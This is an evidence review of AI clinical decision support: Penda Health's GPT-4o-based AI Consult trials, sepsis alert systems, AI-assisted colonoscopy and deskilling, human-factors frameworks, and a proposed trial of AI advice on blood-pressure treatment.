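Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool there called AI Consult. When a clinician leaves an important field of the electronic record, such as diagnosis or medications, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. If GPT-4o finds no problem, the clinician sees a green tick. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that she can choose to read. A red alert opens on the screen, and she has to acknowledge it before continuing, but she can still keep her plan.

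Penda arrived at this design by trial and error. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an earlier version that ran only when a clinician pressed a button, which clinicians did in only about 60% of visits. Penda also tried running the check when a clinician sent the patient on to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take it back.

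From 30 January to 18 April 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics could use the tool. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had AI, rated the records of 5,666 visits chosen at random.

After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Clinicians with the tool also took longer, a median of 16.4 minutes per visit compared with 13.0 without it.

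The raters saw only what the clinicians had written, and clinicians with AI wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490). A good treatment plan included advice to the patient and instructions for follow-up. A clinician who had always given this advice, but started writing it down only after an alert, would seem to make fewer errors. Better note-taking may therefore explain some of the improvement.

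The colours were informative but far from reliable. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment alert was red and in 34% of those where it was green, so a clinician who took green to mean that her treatment plan was sound would often have been wrong.

OpenAI, whose model runs the tool, funded the study, took part in the analysis, and chose the physician raters. Several of its employees were also authors. The raters were blinded, which offers some protection against bias, but an independent test was still desirable.

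### How much did coaching matter?

In the first month, clinicians did little about the red alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with at least one red alert unresolved, about the same as in the group whose alerts were hidden.

Penda then began to promote the tool actively. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained it and coached others, and managers told each clinician what share of her visits ended in red and how she ranked among her peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Except for errors in ordering tests, the tool's effect on the errors that physicians found also grew:

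| Type of error | Reduction in first month (95% interval) | Reduction afterwards (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Korom and colleagues credit the active rollout. It probably helped, but Penda had also repaired the software during the first month, when responses were slow and clinicians could not always see red alerts. For both diagnosis and treatment, the difference between the two periods is small enough to be due to chance. The fall in unresolved alerts is clearer, but the rollout and the repairs are both possible causes.

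Ranking clinicians by their unresolved alerts also rewards them for resolving alerts, whether or not the AI is right. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A clinician in that position has to either switch to a worse plan or leave the alert unresolved and be ranked lower.

### Did the patients do better?

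In a follow-up call eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed patients more thoroughly. From April to July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without an updated version of AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

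Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. Because the possible benefit appeared only after adjustment, it needs to be confirmed in another trial.

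Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, which is a large effect to expect from any tool when 98% of patients recover without trouble. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions, which are rarer still, could take more than 100,000 patients.

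Expert reviewers again judged the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans to be better with AI. But clinicians in this trial could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may have been partly rating GPT-4o's writing. There were few signs that clinicians prescribed differently with AI. Correct use of antibiotics did not differ significantly between the groups, though antibiotic costs were $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, compared with $0.04 for running the model.

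The two groups may also have been more alike than intended. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same network, so some of the control group had probably just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult. If they had learned from it, the trial would underestimate the tool's benefit.

### How clinicians responded to good alerts

The trial also shows how clinicians treat AI advice when they have no extra incentive to follow it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Across all 1,000, clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

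So the clinicians did not fully follow at least 723 of the 918 good alerts, even if every alert they did fully follow was good. Following only part of the advice can be the right choice, but the experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Under-reliance seems to have been a more common problem in these clinics than over-reliance, which experiments with planted errors have drawn attention to. Experts judged only 42 of the 1,000 alerts unsafe or inappropriate to any degree.

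Ignored alerts were a problem in hospitals long before LLMs. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from the hospital record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a hospital where TREWS replaced a pop-up alert that appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria.

Five Johns Hopkins hospitals used TREWS between April 2018 and March 2020. It flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient stays and visits. Clinicians responded to 89% of the flagged cases by recording a judgement, usually within three hours, and agreed that the patient had sepsis in 38% of the cases they judged. They were less likely to respond promptly after a day with many alerts, and more likely to dismiss alerts about real sepsis in the evening or at night.

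Clinicians ordered antibiotics almost two hours sooner for sepsis patients whose alerts they confirmed within three hours than for the others. The alert may have sped up treatment, but clinicians also tended to dismiss alerts about patients without typical symptoms, who would probably have waited longer anyway.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts. The article attributes much of the difference to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS. Accuracy probably matters too, since most of Epic's alerts were false alarms in the evaluation described earlier. The article also credits TREWS with lower mortality from sepsis, but the hospitals did not randomly assign patients to it.

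### Finding polyps with the AI switched off

The evidence of benefit in routine care is stronger for AI image readers than for LLMs. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI can mark possible growths on the screen as she works. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer. AI raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one randomized trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another.

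Those trials measured what doctors found while using AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres began using it routinely. Sánchez reports that the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, which would mean about 60 fewer patients per 1,000.

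The study was observational, and deskilling is only one possible explanation for the fall:

- Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas to find, for example because they were younger.
- Doctors may have been busier and spent less time on each examination.
- Once AI was available, doctors may have chosen which patients to examine without it, and those patients may have differed from the rest.
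- Doctors may have kept their ability but become less watchful, having grown used to the AI marking polyps for them.

Under the last explanation, the AI would still be the cause, but the remedy would be different. A doctor who has become less watchful might recover as soon as she is reminded to look carefully, whereas one who can no longer recognize a flat polyp would presumably need practice. Sánchez calls the result a signal, meaning that it suggests a hypothesis but does not establish it.

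Even if AI caused the whole fall, it could still help patients overall. If AI raises the detection rate by 9 percentage points when it is on, roughly the smaller gain in the two trials, and past use lowers it by 6 points when AI is off, a centre would find more adenomas than before as long as it used AI in more than 40% of colonoscopies. Patients examined without AI would still be worse off. These figures come from different hospitals, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

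A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing them all without it. A second test some weeks later would show whether any lost ability returned.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and learning the AI's mistakes

Deskilling, in the strict sense, is the loss of a skill a doctor already had. The colonoscopy study is the best evidence for it in this field because, of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review, only this one tested doctors without AI after they had become used to it. But the study concerns spotting something on a screen, so it is weak evidence that the ability to choose a drug or plan a cancer treatment fades in the same way.

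A trainee who works with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. This is plausible because the least experienced radiologists relied most on AI in the experiments on wrong advice. Tools that reduce reading workload, as in MASAI, could also leave trainees with fewer images to practise on. The evidence for this risk is indirect, because the wrong-advice experiments tested readers over a few sessions and none followed trainees through years of work with AI.

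Doctors could also learn the AI's mistakes and repeat them when working without it. The closest evidence is an experiment by Vinas and colleagues in which doctors came to believe meaningless AI labels, but the researchers did not test whether the belief lasted.

Penda's clinicians seem to have learned from AI Consult, and the effect may have been mostly good. At the start of the 2025 study, the AI's first response to at least one part of the record was red in 45% of visits with clinicians who could see its alerts. By the end this had fallen to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% among clinicians who could not see them. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common errors before the AI pointed them out.

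However, GPT-4o both gave the clinicians feedback and rated their records. The fall shows that their records came to agree more with GPT-4o, which would also happen if they were learning its mistakes. For example, the clinician with the vomiting patient could have avoided red alerts by no longer giving injections that her patients needed. But physicians found errors in most of the treatment plans that ended in red, so what the clinicians learned was probably useful more often than not.

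It is also unclear whether the clinicians would keep these habits without the tool. The 2026 trial could help answer this with little extra effort, because its control group worked without AI Consult and Penda should know which of them had used it in the earlier study. If those clinicians made fewer errors than others in the control group, that would suggest they had kept some of what they learned.

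## What do human-factors researchers propose to study and to change?

Human-factors researchers argue that understanding how AI affects patient care requires studying the whole workplace where people use it. At Penda Health, for example, clinicians left fewer red alerts unresolved after Penda repaired its software and respected colleagues began coaching them, although neither change gave the AI more medical knowledge.

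### The work system

*Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI*, a 2021 white paper from the UK's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors (CIEHF), describes a work system as people, their tasks, their tools, the physical setting and the organization, all subject to outside influences such as the law. These parts interact to produce care, so a new tool can affect parts of the system that its designers never considered.

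The paper gives an example of problems that testing an algorithm's accuracy would not reveal. Google Health built an AI system to find eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, and on past images it was about as accurate as specialists. When clinics in Thailand began using it, the lighting in some rooms spoiled the photographs, and the AI rejected many images that human readers could have assessed. Staff retook pictures several times, patients waited longer, and some patients got referrals they didn't need. Slow internet connections also caused backlogs.

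Human-factors researchers prefer redesigning work to telling people to behave differently. For example, after a doctor accepts a wrong dose, the researchers might add the usual range to the screen or have a pharmacist check such prescriptions.

Human-factors researchers also warn against relying on a person to catch the machine's errors. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation". One is that people have to take over when automation fails, but they lose the practice they need when automation does the work. AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, similarly warns that human review of AI output depends on people reviewing it effectively and consistently, which they often don't.

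### Workload, awareness and teamwork

Workload is the demand a task places on a person. CIEHF cites a study of a US emergency department where physicians spent around 40% of their time entering data and less than 30% on direct patient care. In a busy ten-hour shift, a physician might click a mouse 4,000 times. AI could reduce this burden by drafting notes, or add to it by requiring extra data. Researchers can measure workload by timing tasks or by using a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Too little work can also cause mistakes, because people who only monitor a machine tend to stop paying attention.

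Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. For example, an anaesthetist notices that a patient's blood pressure has dropped, works out why, and anticipates how the patient will respond to a drug. An AI system that displays only a recommendation may leave the anaesthetist less aware of the patient's condition. Researchers can measure this awareness by pausing a simulated operation without warning and asking her about the patient.

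Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, show how AI can lack this awareness too. Two patients can have identical measurements at one moment, although one is recovering and nearly ready to go home and the other is getting worse and will soon need critical care. A model given only those measurements makes the same prediction for both.

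Teams also need a shared understanding of who does what. Suppose a doctor thinks the AI adjusts doses for kidney disease, and the pharmacist thinks the doctor does it. If the AI only checks for drug interactions, nobody adjusts the dose.

In a handover, one clinician gives another responsibility for a patient and the information needed to continue the care. A night doctor might reject the AI's choice of antibiotic because the patient once reacted badly to it. If she doesn't mention this in the morning, her colleague may accept the same recommendation.

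Speaking up means telling a teammate, even a more senior one, that they may be making a mistake. A nurse might question a doctor's prescription of penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it. She may find this harder if the AI has also recommended penicillin, because she would then be contradicting both the doctor and the AI.

### Is AI a teammate?

Comparing AI to a teammate is useful when it makes designers consider what good teammates do. CIEHF's model of teamwork includes monitoring one another's work, helping an overloaded colleague, and confirming that a message has been understood. A designer can ask whether staff can see what the AI is doing, and whether it warns them when it lacks essential information. Penda's software used red alerts to warn clinicians of possible problems.

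Comparing AI to a colleague is misleading when it suggests that the AI knows what a colleague would know. CIEHF gives the example of a pump that adjusts a patient's medication automatically. If a clinician gives another drug and doesn't record it, the pump can't account for it, but a nurse at the bedside might have seen it happen. A colleague can also be held responsible for bad advice. Her agreement is stronger evidence if she formed her opinion independently, but in Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI's supposedly independent analysis often repeated the physician's own diagnoses.

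CIEHF is cautious about calling AI a team member, and cites experimental research from outside healthcare suggesting that AI can make high-performing teams worse. Sokol and colleagues object to the term "decision support" because many such tools give doctors a finished conclusion that competes with their own judgement. The word "teammate" is probably more useful for prompting designers' thinking than for describing AI to staff, who may then expect more of the software than it can do.

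### Five questions about AI and diagnosis

Brunyé, Mitroff and Elmore (2026) propose five research questions in *Artificial intelligence and computer-aided diagnosis in diagnostic decisions*. They point to computer-aided diagnosis in mammography as an earlier disappointment. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* reports that after US regulators approved the technology in the late 1990s, it significantly increased the share of women called back for more tests without improving outcomes.

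UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* outlines the next steps for researchers: comparing designs in clinical settings, studying how AI affects trust and decisions, observing how doctors' skills develop, and building systems that adjust the help they give.

**What information should the AI show, and in what format?** A bright mark on a scan may draw a radiologist's attention away from a second problem. Researchers could present the same finding as a mark, a percentage or a sentence, and track radiologists' eye movements. They could include scans with a second abnormality that the AI missed. For treatment decisions, they could compare showing doctors a single recommended drug, a list of options, or a summary of the patient's data with no recommendation.

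The AI could give its opinion immediately, after the doctor's first review, or only when she switches it on. Brunyé and colleagues think the evidence favours the last two, although trials in which doctors review the case before seeing the AI's advice have had mixed results. A clinic could randomly assign each shift to one of the three options. The analysis should compare all the patients on each type of shift, including those for whom the doctor left the AI off. Doctors will probably switch it on for difficult cases, so comparing only the cases in which they used it would make the AI look worse than it is.

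**How should the AI show its reasoning?** UCLA Health mentions explanations that answer "what if" questions. For example, a doctor could enter worse kidney function and see whether the recommended dose changes. If the kidneys clear the drug but the dose stays the same, she has a reason to doubt the advice. The heat maps that failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice in Jabbour and colleagues' trial did not allow such a test. An experiment could randomly assign doctors to a fixed explanation, a "what if" tool or no explanation, and give all of them both right and wrong advice.

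**How does AI affect bias and complacency?** Complacency here means checking less carefully because the AI is usually right. Most experiments can't measure it well because their AI is wrong too often. Sánchez warns against applying Dratsch and colleagues' figures directly to practice, partly for this reason. People also tend to miss rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites research in which accurate computer aids reduced this problem in cancer screening, but inaccurate ones led readers to miss more cancers.

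Researchers could randomly assign doctors to AIs with different error rates and follow them for several weeks. Suppose doctors accept 60% of the errors from an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases, but 30% of the errors from one that is wrong in 30% of cases. They are more complacent with the more accurate AI, but they accept only 12 errors per 1,000 cases with it, compared with 90 with the other. Studies of complacency should therefore report both the share of AI errors that doctors accept and the number they accept per 1,000 cases.

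**What does long-term reliance do to skills?** Brunyé and colleagues worry most about trainees and about conditions doctors rarely see. CIEHF notes that "smart" infusion pumps have already weakened some nurses' ability to calculate doses. Training programmes could randomly assign new doctors to use AI from the start or after a year without it, then test everyone without AI every six months. The study would take years, and the tool would probably change during it.

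The five questions are mainly about a doctor and a diagnostic tool, so they leave out much of the work system, including the nurses and pharmacists who carry out treatment. Other researchers have focused more on how a tool fits into people's work. In the survey *Advancing Diagnostic Safety Research*, 49 researchers rated possible studies, and the top-ranked question was how to build better evidence on diagnostic decision support, including how to integrate it into the work of clinicians and patients.

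Researchers have also rarely studied patient outcomes. For their review of how clinicians and AI work together, *Human Factors and Technological Characteristics Influencing the Interaction of Medical Professionals*, Knop and colleagues (2022) read 101 articles in full. Seven met their criteria, and only one of those discussed patient outcomes. The Penda trials have since measured them, but most of the experiments on AI advice still measure only the doctor's decision.

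### Eight principles and a reporting checklist

The CIEHF white paper is advice for people who design, buy, regulate or use AI. The DECIDE-AI guideline is narrower and covers what researchers should report when they first try an AI system on a small scale in real care (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*). It drew on 151 experts from 18 countries and has 17 items specific to AI, plus ten that would suit most studies.

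| CIEHF principle | Closest DECIDE-AI requirement |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | No separate item, though researchers must describe their human-factors methods |
| Workload | No separate item |
| Automation bias | How often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice, and whether it changed their minds |
| Explanation and trust | None |
| Human-AI teaming | How the AI fitted into the work, and who made the final decision |
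| Training | What training users received, and how their performance changed with experience |
| Relationships between staff and patients | No separate item, though researchers must state how patients helped with the study |
| Ethical issues | Any methods used for an ethical goal, such as fairness |

Researchers disagree most clearly about explanation and trust. CIEHF recommends that AI explain its behaviour and let users question it, partly to reduce automation bias. Vasey and colleagues considered both subjects important for future research but left them out because there was no accepted way to measure them. Later experiments support their caution about explanations, which have often failed to stop doctors from following wrong advice.

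Following either document doesn't guarantee a good tool or a good study. CIEHF sets no limit for acceptable workload, for example, and describes its aim as starting a conversation. Researchers can satisfy a DECIDE-AI item by stating that they didn't do something and explaining why. A hospital could still use both documents by asking a supplier for evidence on each of the eight principles and for an early study that follows the DECIDE-AI checklist.

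DECIDE-AI also treats a comparison group as optional at this stage, because a small study usually can't show whether a tool improves care. A small study can find practical faults, like those Penda had to repair during a large comparison, and researchers can fix them while the study is still running.

### Is reliance the wrong thing to measure?

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers depend too much on measures of trust, reliance, acceptance, and performance on the AI's own task. These measures suit situations in which a doctor accepts or rejects the AI's answer to her exact question, but much clinical work is different.

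A doctor may take one idea from an AI's recommendation and reject the rest. She may respond differently to advice that interrupts her at the bedside than to advice an experimenter asks her to read. Even a wrong diagnosis from the AI could prompt a useful test or an earlier follow-up visit. She may also use the AI in ways its designers didn't plan, such as showing its explanation to a patient or using it to justify a decision to colleagues.

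Sivaraman and colleagues propose measuring whether AI helps clinicians achieve their larger goals. In a study, radiologists could write diagnoses in their own words, as they do for real patients, instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a label. Researchers could also simulate conversations with patients or between members of a care team. Sivaraman and colleagues caution against assuming that findings about AI as an alert system will apply to AI as an assistant or a reference manual.

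*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes AI's influence by what the doctor does with the information. In its sepsis cases, AI information helped clinicians resolve contradictions, consider alternatives or settle on a preferred plan. These descriptions could reveal influence that a switch rate misses, but they don't show whether the resulting plan was better for the patient.

*Over-Relying on Reliance* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Its objection to reliance measures is strongest for treatment decisions, where doctors can adopt part of a plan and several plans may be acceptable. It is weaker for clear errors. If the AI recommends ten times the safe dose, a hospital needs to know what share of doctors give that dose. Measures of "value" can mislead too, because doctors may like advice that doesn't improve their decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues don't want to abandon reliance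 measures altogether, and a good trial could use them for clear errors while judging the tool mainly by patient outcomes.

### A trial of AI advice on treatment

Researchers could study whether AI advice on drugs for high blood pressure improves patients' health. The subject is suitable because doctors prescribe these drugs often, have several reasonable ones to choose from, and can tell within months from a patient's blood pressure whether the treatment is working.

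The researchers would first run a small study in two clinics, following DECIDE-AI, and fix any faults. They would then choose one version of the AI for the main trial and randomly assign whole clinics to three groups. Assigning clinics is better than assigning individual doctors, because the tool may change the work of nurses and pharmacists, and doctors in the same clinic talk to one another. In all three groups, the doctor would enter a draft plan for each patient before seeing anything else:

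- In the first group, the screen would ask her to confirm or change the plan, with no advice.
- In the second, it would show the AI's recommendation, labelled as coming from AI.
- In the third, it would show the same text, signed by a pharmacist.

The first group would get a second look at the plan, so a difference between the groups couldn't be due to the second look alone. The third group would show whether doctors respond differently to advice from a machine. So that the signature is truthful, a pharmacist would read every recommendation in the second and third groups and withhold any she wouldn't sign. The drawback is that the trial would test only AI advice that a pharmacist had already screened. The doctors would agree in advance that they might not learn every detail of the study until it ended.

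#### Planted errors

Each doctor would review four fictional patient records a week for 50 weeks, with the same kind of advice as her group normally receives. The records would be fictional because it would be wrong to plant errors in the advice for real patients. If an audit had found that the AI was wrong in 5% of cases, the researchers would plant errors in the advice for ten of the 200 records. Experts would have to agree that each error was clear, such as recommending a drug that the patient is allergic to.

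The long period is necessary because errors are rare at a realistic error rate. In an experiment with six cases and a 5% error rate, each doctor would see an average of only 0.3 wrong recommendations. With 75 doctors in each group, this trial would collect 750 decisions on the records with planted errors. Doctors who receive no advice would review the same records, which would show whether wrong advice makes decisions worse than no advice. Doctors may be more careful with records they know are fictional, so the trial could underestimate over-reliance.

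#### How many patients?

The main outcome would be systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, after six months. Suppose it varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg and the researchers want to detect a difference of 3 mmHg between two groups. If they accept a 5% risk of a false positive and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the number of patients in each group is:

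2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 3² = 392

Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results, so each one adds less information than a patient from a separate clinic would. If 2% of the variation in blood pressure is between clinics and each clinic enrols 100 patients, the number of patients needed must be multiplied by 1 + (99 × 0.02) = 2.98. That makes 1,168 patients, or 12 clinics, in each group. Fifteen clinics per group, with five doctors each, would allow for some patients dropping out and bring the whole trial to 45 clinics and 4,500 patients.

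This is far fewer than the 100,000 patients that a trial of deaths and hospital admissions might need, because every patient has a blood pressure reading. But blood pressure is only a substitute measure for strokes and heart attacks, and overtreatment can cause fainting and kidney damage. The researchers should therefore record these harms for at least a year and use health registers to follow patients for longer. They should also measure consultation times and the workload of everyone in the clinic, since a tool could help doctors by moving work to nurses.

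After the year of advice, all the doctors would work through another set of fictional records without advice. Comparing their scores with those from a similar test taken before the trial would show whether the doctors who had used AI had lost skill.

#### What the results could mean

If patients did equally well whether the advice carried the AI's or the pharmacist's signature, and better than patients whose doctors had no advice, the benefit would come from the content of the advice. If doctors accepted more planted errors from the AI than from the pharmacist, that would be evidence of a bias towards machines. Qazi and colleagues' trial could not provide such evidence. If doctors accepted equally many from both, a warning about AI alone would be too narrow, and the clinic would do better to have someone check all advice on dangerous drugs.

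Patients could also do better overall even if doctors followed many of the planted errors, which would give the clinic good reason to keep the AI and add a separate check for dangerous prescriptions. Better models would probably be out by the time the results appeared, so the exact size of the benefit would be out of date. The comparison between the AI and the pharmacist should stay useful for longer because it depends less on how good the model is.
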